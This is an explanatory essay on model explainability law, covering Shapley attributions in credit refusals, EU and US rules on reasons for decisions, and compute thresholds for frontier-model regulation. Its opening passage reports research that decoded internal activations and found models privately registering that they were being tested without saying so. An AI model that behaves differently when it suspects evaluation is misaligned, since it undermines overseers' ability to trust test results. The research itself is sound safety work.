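The sample may be misleading if the model recognizes a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated hidden values from 50 random tokens in each of many transcripts into words, and flagged a transcript if any of the 50 descriptions referred to being tested. They flagged two transcripts from ordinary coding work (4 per cent), both about designing tests. The rate was above 5 per cent in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The percentages depend on the arbitrary choice of 50 tokens, so they are useful only for comparison. Rewriting the prompts to look more like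 real requests lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations where the researchers tried it.

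## Credit scoring: a right to an explanation whatever the model

In both the EU and the United States, a lender that refuses a loan often owes the applicant an explanation of that decision, whether its model is a short table of points or a deep network. Credit scoring can therefore show what explanation applicants can demand when a model is opaque, and how far a lender can comply without anyone interpreting the model's hidden layers.

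### One refusal, three models

Suppose a lender uses a points scorecard with four factors and approves anyone who scores at least 60. One applicant scores 50.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 15 | 18 | 30 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| Debt | 10 | 14 | 16 |
| Time in current job | 20 | 17 | 22 |
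| Total | 50 | 61 | 81 |

Everyone can see how this model works, but the main reason for the refusal still depends on the comparison. Next to people who just passed, the applicant lost most on length of residence (7 points). Next to all applicants, she lost most on payment history (15 points). The official US interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, accepts both comparisons. (The CFPB is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the rules on consumer credit.)

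If the lender switches to an ensemble that adds up the outputs of 500 decision trees, it could print the applicant's path through every tree, but that would not amount to a reason. A neural network has no readable paths to print. For either model, the lender can use an attribution method, which divides the output among the inputs. A common one is SHAP, which uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

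### How Shapley values work

Imagine revealing the applicant's details one at a time and noting how much each one changes the output we'd expect. The change may depend on what we already know, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order. As Bassan and colleagues write it, the value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)).

Here n is the number of inputs and S is a set of inputs revealed before i. The term v(S) is the average output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest vary as they do in a comparison group. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

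Take a model with two yes-or-no inputs that estimates the risk of default as follows.

| | No high debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 10% | 10% |
| Missed payment | 30% | 70% |

The lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 35 per cent. In the comparison group, half the people have a missed payment and half have high debt, independently of each other, so the average risk is 30 per cent. The applicant has both problems, so her risk is 70 per cent.

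If we reveal the missed payment first, the expected risk rises from 30 to 50, and the debt then raises it to 70. If we reveal the debt first, the risk rises from 30 to 40, and the missed payment then raises it to 70. The missed payment adds 20 in one order and 30 in the other, which average to a Shapley value of 25. The debt adds 20 and 10, so its value is 15. The two values sum to 40, the gap between the applicant's risk and the average.

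Like the explanations Barceló and colleagues studied, Shapley values depend only on a model's inputs and outputs, so they give the same reasons for a tree ensemble and a neural network that produce the same four risks. On a scorecard, an input adds the same number of points whatever order the inputs are added in, so if we treat the inputs as independent, its Shapley value is the applicant's points for that input minus the group's average. The two comparisons the CFPB accepts are therefore Shapley values for two comparison groups.

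With 23 inputs there are about 8.4 million sets to consider, so software usually estimates the values from a sample. Bassan and colleagues prove that exact values for an ensemble's yes-or-no decision are #P-hard to compute. Values for the ensemble's total score are easier to compute, because a lender can calculate them for each tree and add them up.

### How attributions can mislead

The applicant can't learn from Shapley values what would have changed the decision. Paying off her debt would cut her risk from 70 to 30, and the lender would approve her. But if she reads that the debt added 15 points to her risk, she may conclude that paying it off would leave her at 55, still far above the limit. The debt matters much more in combination with a missed payment than alone, and a single averaged number doesn't show this.

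Two versions of the same method can also give different answers about whether the model used an input. Suppose a model uses only missed payments, but everyone in the data with a missed payment lives in one postcode and nobody else does. One version of v(S) averages over people who share the revealed details. Revealing the postcode is then as informative as revealing the missed payment, so each gets half the credit, even though the model ignores postcodes. Another version, which Bassan and colleagues say is common in practice, treats the inputs as independent and gives the postcode zero. Zero is correct here, but this version reaches it by running the model on combinations of inputs that never occur in the data, where a network's output may be arbitrary.

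*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a real dispute of this kind. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again after release. The news organization ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS's scores that relied partly on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history. An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs well and still rely on inputs the model never used.

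### What EU law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect them, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

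In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make or end a contract, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. In such cases, credit agencies can no longer argue that they only supply a score and that someone else decides.

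In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court turned to what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by a credit agency found that she wasn't creditworthy. The agency told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score showing very good credit standing, which contradicted the result that led to the refusal. It argued that trade secrecy protected the rest.

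The Court held that she had a genuine right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She had to be able to understand which of her data the agency had used, so that she could contest the decision. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company must explain its model even if the model is complex. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much the person may see.

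The legal test is stricter than researchers' test for opacity, because the customer, not an expert, has to understand the explanation. Even a simple model can fail it. The Austrian court's expert wanted the agency to disclose a value for each factor and the ranges within which that value stays the same. That sounds much more like a description of a scorecard than of a neural network.

The Court suggested a form of explanation that works for any model. It said national courts may find that telling people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result is enough. In the two-input example, the lender could write, "Without the high debt, we would have approved you." This is exactly true, and the lender can check it by running the model once more. But it doesn't explain why the model penalizes the combination of high debt and a missed payment so heavily. The lender also has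 to choose which change to report, because removing the missed payment would have reversed the decision too, though the applicant can't undo a missed payment.

### What US law requires

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires creditors to tell applicants why they were refused credit. According to the legislative history of its 1976 amendments, quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, applicants should learn, for example, that they were refused because they hadn't lived in the area long enough or had recently changed jobs.

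Regulation B, published by the CFPB, sets the detailed rules. Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender generally has 30 days to notify a consumer and must either state the specific principal reasons or say how to obtain them. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender considered or scored. If a loan officer made the decision without a model, the reasons must come from what that person reviewed.

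This rule requires less of lenders than the CJEU does. They need not say how or why a factor counted against someone, so "length of residence" is enough. They must give the real factor even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear, as with "age of automobile". A lender that uses a neural network therefore has to identify correctly which inputs mattered most, but doesn't have to interpret the network's hidden neurons. If it used the version of SHAP that credits a postcode the model doesn't use, and gave the postcode as a reason, it would break the rule. It would also break the rule if it gave a reason written by a language model, unless that reason matched the factors behind the decision.

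The CFPB issued two circulars applying these rules to complex algorithms. The 2022 circular covered lenders' duty to give reasons when they use such algorithms, and the 2023 circular covered the sample forms that many lenders copy. In its 2023 announcement, the CFPB said that a lender who cut someone's credit limit because of their spending would probably need to describe the specific behavior, not just "purchasing history". The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. The law firm Krieg DeVault reports that the CFPB thinks even lawful guidance should return only if it is needed to reduce the burden of compliance.

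The withdrawal removed the bureau's advice but left the regulation in place. According to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an April 2026 rule, in force since July 21, changed other parts of Regulation B but not the section on reasons. Lenders with complex models therefore still have to give specific and accurate reasons.

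The 2026 rule may still matter for opaque models, because it ended liability under Regulation B for practices that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group without adequate justification. Regulators could detect such effects by comparing outcomes across groups, without understanding the model. They now have to show intentional discrimination, which is harder when nobody knows what a network's weights represent. A fair-housing group has sued to overturn the rule but didn't ask the court to suspend it in the meantime. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments will continue into January 2027.

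States can require more. From January 1, 2027, Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and to let them correct errors, as Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. Customers will be able to spot a wrong address or a debt that isn't theirs, but a list of data doesn't show which item mattered.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

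Rudin thinks lenders, courts and hospitals should avoid these problems by using models that people can read. She argues that if an explanation matched a black box perfectly, it could replace the black box. If it agrees with the model only 90 per cent of the time, one person in ten gets a wrong explanation, and nobody knows which people are affected.

This is a strong argument against a second model that imitates the first for every applicant, such as Craven and Shavlik's trees. It is weaker against a statement about one decision, such as "Without the high debt, we would have approved you", which is true even though it can't replace the model.

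Rudin also calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. She says that simple and complex models usually perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful inputs. She also says that a three-rule model based on age and past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which she co-wrote, expresses doubt that high-stakes decisions ever need a black box.

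In 2018 the credit scoring company FICO released data on home equity credit lines and challenged researchers to predict repayment and explain their predictions. IBM's entry, which *AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes, used only two rules with three conditions each. It was 72 per cent accurate, compared with about 74 per cent for the best models. It would therefore make about 200 more wrong predictions for every 10,000 applicants, enough for a large lender to notice. But *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) reports 73.8 per cent accuracy for another interpretable model, and none of the models it was compared with did significantly better.

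These results are good evidence for Rudin's claim about this kind of data, but much weaker evidence about other kinds, because people had already turned the credit data into meaningful inputs. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) points out that each of FICO's 23 inputs was itself interpretable, and that most algorithms perform about equally well on such data. Pixels and amino acids aren't interpretable in this way. Rudin accepts that deep learning performs much better on images and that interpretability is harder to define there, though she thinks designers can build in some interpretability without losing accuracy.

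Critics can also ask what counts as interpretable. Rudin says there can be no all-purpose definition, but she often favors models with few parts, because people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. Fewer inputs also leave less room for mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, and if each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being mistyped, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one error.

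The model that scored 73.8 per cent is a "two-layer additive risk model", which combines related inputs into subscales and then combines the subscales into a risk. It is in effect a small network with a hidden layer, but its designers gave each hidden neuron a meaning, so a lender can read the result in stages. A hidden layer therefore doesn't have to make a credit model opaque. However, the hidden layer hardly improved accuracy here, since a single-layer version scored 73.6 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error. The comparison therefore can't show how much accuracy would be lost by making the hidden layer readable on a task that needs one.

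## Laws that single out a class of models

Credit laws apply to the decision, so a lender must give a refused borrower reasons whatever model it used. Other rules apply only to certain models, and most of the recent rules of this kind cover the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. If lawmakers had singled out these models for their opacity, they would have needed evidence that other networks are easier to explain. EU lawmakers give opacity as a reason for some rules, but those rules apply to all kinds of models.

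### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU AI Act contains two sets of rules that apply under different conditions. One covers high-risk AI systems and depends on what people use a system for. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as the National Law Review reports. AI in a product such as a medical device also counts as high-risk if it has a safety role and EU law requires an outside assessment of the product. A tree ensemble and a language model that score the same loan applicants therefore fall into the same category.

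Opacity is an official reason for these rules. The AI Act's *Recital 72*, part of the introduction explaining the law's purpose, refers to the "opacity and complexity of certain AI systems" and calls for transparency in high-risk systems. It doesn't mention general-purpose models. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, lists "a lack of transparency" among the risks inherent to AI systems, along with bias, unpredictable behavior and poor accuracy.

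Article 13, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough that deployers, the organizations that use it, can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system must come with instructions covering its purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable".

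Interpreting a network's output is easier than explaining why the network produced it. Suppose a network gives a scan a score of 0.7. A doctor can interpret the score if the instructions state that 70 per cent of scans with that score turned out to show cancer, and that the network is unreliable for patients with implants. This information doesn't explain why the network gave the scan 0.7 rather than 0.2. Under Recital 72, deployers should also understand how the system works, but recitals don't create duties by themselves. A network whose workings no expert can understand could therefore probably satisfy Article 13 if its maker had tested it well.

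Under Article 86, someone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask the deployer what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right covers the uses in Annex III, apart from critical infrastructure, and applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. It doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a product, so if a network misread a patient's scan, the patient would have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

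### A delay for the rules about opacity

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026. The Omnibus moved them to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union said it delayed them because the technical standards and the national authorities that are supposed to supervise the rules were not ready. It did not argue that providers would be unable to explain their models.

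Some systems may be exempt for much longer. If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only if its design later changes significantly. A lender that bought a credit network in November 2027 and left the design alone would not have to meet Article 13 a month later. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

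Article 86 has formally applied since August 2, 2026, because the amended Article 113, as published by the compliance company Holistic AI, doesn't list it among the postponed provisions. But the right probably has little practical effect before December 2027. Article 86 refers to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply yet. The exemption for older systems also seems to cover everything now in use.

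The Commission may also relax Article 13 for medical devices and some other products, where product law already gives equal protection. It has until August 2027 to specify those cases.

The Omnibus does sort high-risk systems by technology, but only to specify which kinds each independent body is competent to assess, since some of these systems need independent assessment. Its codes distinguish symbolic AI, machine learning (on structured data, audio, text or images) and generative AI. The same transparency requirements apply whichever code a system has. The codes suggest that lawmakers thought different technologies call for different expertise, but not that they thought only one technology is opaque.

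### General-purpose models and training compute

The second set of rules covers general-purpose AI models. Article 3 defines these as models that display "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other systems. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before they reach the market.

Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a simpler test. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and it can generate language or can generate images or video from text.

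For an ordinary transformer, a common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes a prediction, and back-propagation takes about twice as much work again. With a billion parameters, a model reaches 10²³ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission chose the threshold because it is typical for models of that size trained on a large amount of data. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the guidelines list eight reference models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, which took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

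Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) shows that an earlier draft set the threshold at 10²² FLOP. The Commission raised it to 10²³ because several models below that level came from universities and research non-profits, and it didn't think the Act should cover such models. The tenfold increase therefore reflects a decision about whom to regulate, not a finding that models become harder to explain at 10²³ FLOP.

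The Commission's reason for including language is also about ability. Models that generate language can use it "to communicate, store knowledge, and reason", and according to the guidelines, no other type of output gives a model such a wide range of capabilities. A model trained only to play chess or predict the weather is out of scope even at 10²⁴ FLOP. A model that only transcribes speech meets the numerical test because it outputs text, but it is out of scope because its task is narrow. Conversely, a model below the threshold is in scope if it turns out to be general.

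Two networks from earlier sections show that this test has little to do with opacity. The one-layer language model that puzzled Bricken and colleagues learned from 100 billion tokens. To reach 10²³ FLOP on that much text, a model would need about 170 billion parameters, far more than theirs had. The largest version of Evo 2, the DNA model, has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9 trillion base pairs, which took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twenty times the threshold. But it doesn't meet the test either, because it generates DNA and not language.

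### What providers of general-purpose models must do

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must document the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy use. They must also give information to companies that build on the model, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. These duties don't include explaining why the model gives a particular answer, and a provider could accurately describe every layer and data source without knowing what any neuron represents.

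Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which Article 3 ties to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which is about what it takes to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it, but can argue that the model lacks those capabilities despite the amount of compute used. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft, and test it, including by trying to make it misbehave.

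The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The criteria quoted in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* include the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, but not whether experts can interpret the model.

The Commission must adjust the threshold as technology changes. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that a review was among the Commission's plans for the year. Better training methods can produce the same capabilities with less computing, so a fixed threshold gradually misses more of the models it was meant to cover.

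The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026, though providers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Omnibus also strengthened the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, which now supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office can inspect premises and order companies to give it access to their systems and "explanations relating to" them. Of the rules linked to general-purpose models, this power comes closest to requiring an explanation. However, the explanation goes to the regulator rather than the user, and the law doesn't specify that it must cover the model's internal workings. A company would presumably have to explain what it knows, but it may not know much.

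### Frontier-model laws in three US states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses a higher threshold. It covers "frontier models", general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law aims to prevent catastrophes that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for instance because a model helped someone make a biological weapon, carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's control. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they deal with such risks.

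New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and also applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers, a payments news site. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

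None of the three laws gives people a right to an explanation of a model's output. An auditor doesn't need to be able to interpret a model to check whether a company followed its own safety framework. Opacity may still be part of why such laws rely on frameworks, tests and incident reports. If experts could tell from a model's weights whether it would help someone make a weapon, a regulator could require an inspection of the weights instead.

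### US bank guidance that leaves generative AI out

US bank regulators also treat generative AI separately, but by leaving it out of their guidance on model risk. Their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, told banks how to check the models they rely on, and predated modern generative AI. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

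A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that act with some independence) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still applies to other AI models and to traditional statistical ones. The regulators treat complexity as a source of risk for every model in scope, but they don't claim that generative models are harder to explain.

The guidance says a bank should normally check whether a model's design makes sense in theory. If that isn't practical for a model that people can't easily read, the guidance suggests "interpretability measures" or comparison with other models. So the regulators expected banks to use opaque non-generative models and didn't regard opacity as a reason to prohibit them.

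The guidance can cover one model and exclude another that is equally hard to interpret. A bank that wants to sort customer complaints by urgency could use a transformer that outputs only an urgency score, which the guidance would cover if the bank treats it as a model. The bank could instead ask a chatbot to write "urgent" or "not urgent", which the guidance would not cover. The chatbot's transformer may be much larger, but the bank would be using it for the same job.

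The exclusion has limited legal consequences because the guidance isn't binding. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors won't criticize a bank just for departing from it. They can still act against unsafe practices, and banks are supposed to choose suitable controls for tools the guidance leaves out. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers have to work out many of the problems with AI agents themselves. The exclusion may be temporary, since CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) notes that the regulators plan to ask for information about generative and agentic AI.

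### What each rule reaches

The table treats a small language model as one trained with less than 10²³ FLOP that can't do a wide range of tasks.

| Rule | Trigger | Must someone explain outputs? | Deep medical-image or credit network | Small language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Use | Deployers must be able to interpret outputs; people can ask about decisions in most Annex III uses | Credit from December 2027, medical devices from August 2028 | Only in a high-risk use |
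| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Generality, usually with more than 10²³ FLOP | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | No | No | No |
| California, SB 53 | General model above 10²⁶ operations | No | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Model above 10²⁶ operations, large developer | No | No | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developer | No | No | No |
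| US bank guidance | A bank's quantitative models, except generative and agentic AI | No, but suggests interpretability measures | Credit only | Not if generative |

Only one rule in the table requires outputs to be understandable, and it is the only one that applies based on how a system is used. The rules that apply based on the class of model require documents, tests or reports.

### Too little and too much

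A law that required explanations only for decisions made with language models, on the grounds that these models are opaque, would cover too little. Other deep networks can be just as hard to explain. A lender could avoid the law by replacing its language model with a deep network that takes only numbers as input, and loan applicants would be no better off.

The law would also cover too much. People use language models to write birthday poems and rephrase emails, where nobody needs to know why the model picked one word over another. An explanation matters when a decision harms someone or an error is hard to notice, which depends on how the model is used. The law would even apply to tiny language models whose circuits researchers have worked out.

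The European consumer organization BEUC supports a right to explanation that doesn't depend on the type of model. Its *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that people must always be able to get meaningful explanations of AI-driven decisions that affect them individually, such as those about credit, insurance, jobs and housing. BEUC also warns about generative AI, but it bases its case for explanations on the effect on consumers, who can't challenge an unfair decision without knowing the reasons for it.

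None of the real laws singles out a class of models for being opaque, so this argument works only against the imaginary one. The EU attached its concern about opacity to high-risk uses, and it regulates general-purpose models because of what they can do and how widely they spread. In an explanatory document, the European Commission notes that only a handful of companies currently develop models with systemic risk, and that training one is estimated to cost tens of millions. A company that supplies a model to thousands of others can spread one flaw to all of them, whereas a flaw in a single hospital's image network mostly affects that hospital's patients. California's list of catastrophes is also about capability and control, such as helping someone build a weapon, which a chess network can't do however opaque it is.

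Critics can still object that language is an imperfect sign of dangerous capability. A DNA model might help someone design a harmful organism without producing any text. The EU's guidelines allow exceptions only for models that perform a wide range of tasks, and a specialized biological model may be too narrow to qualify. This objection is reasonable, but it is about which risks the rules cover, not how well people understand the model.

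Defenders of class-based rules also point out that compute is easy to measure. The Commission admits that it is an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capability, but a provider can estimate it from two numbers it already knows, often before training ends, and small companies can quickly check whether they are affected. Opacity has no comparable unit, and counting the neurons that have a clear function can rank models differently from counting the neurons needed per token. A law with an opacity threshold would have to choose between such measures, and companies would have strong reason to dispute the result.

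Compute would be a poor substitute for that missing measure. Training a model with one billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about as much compute as training one with ten billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens. Both are just at the EU's threshold, but the second has ten times as many parameters for an analyst to trace. Compute depends on model size, which seems to make models harder to explain, and also on the amount of training data, whose effect on legibility is much less clear.

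The remaining defence of singling out one class of models is that other laws deal with other models. This is largely true of credit, because borrowers in the EU and the United States already have a right to be told the reasons for a decision. It is less true of medicine in the EU, where product-safety law applies but the AI Act's transparency rule doesn't yet. The Commission can already fine the provider of a general-purpose model for poor documentation, but the transparency rule, the Act's main answer to opacity, has been delayed and won't apply to a new image network in a hospital until August 2028. A network that goes on sale before then may never have to comply, unless its design changes significantly or its maker intends it for public authorities.
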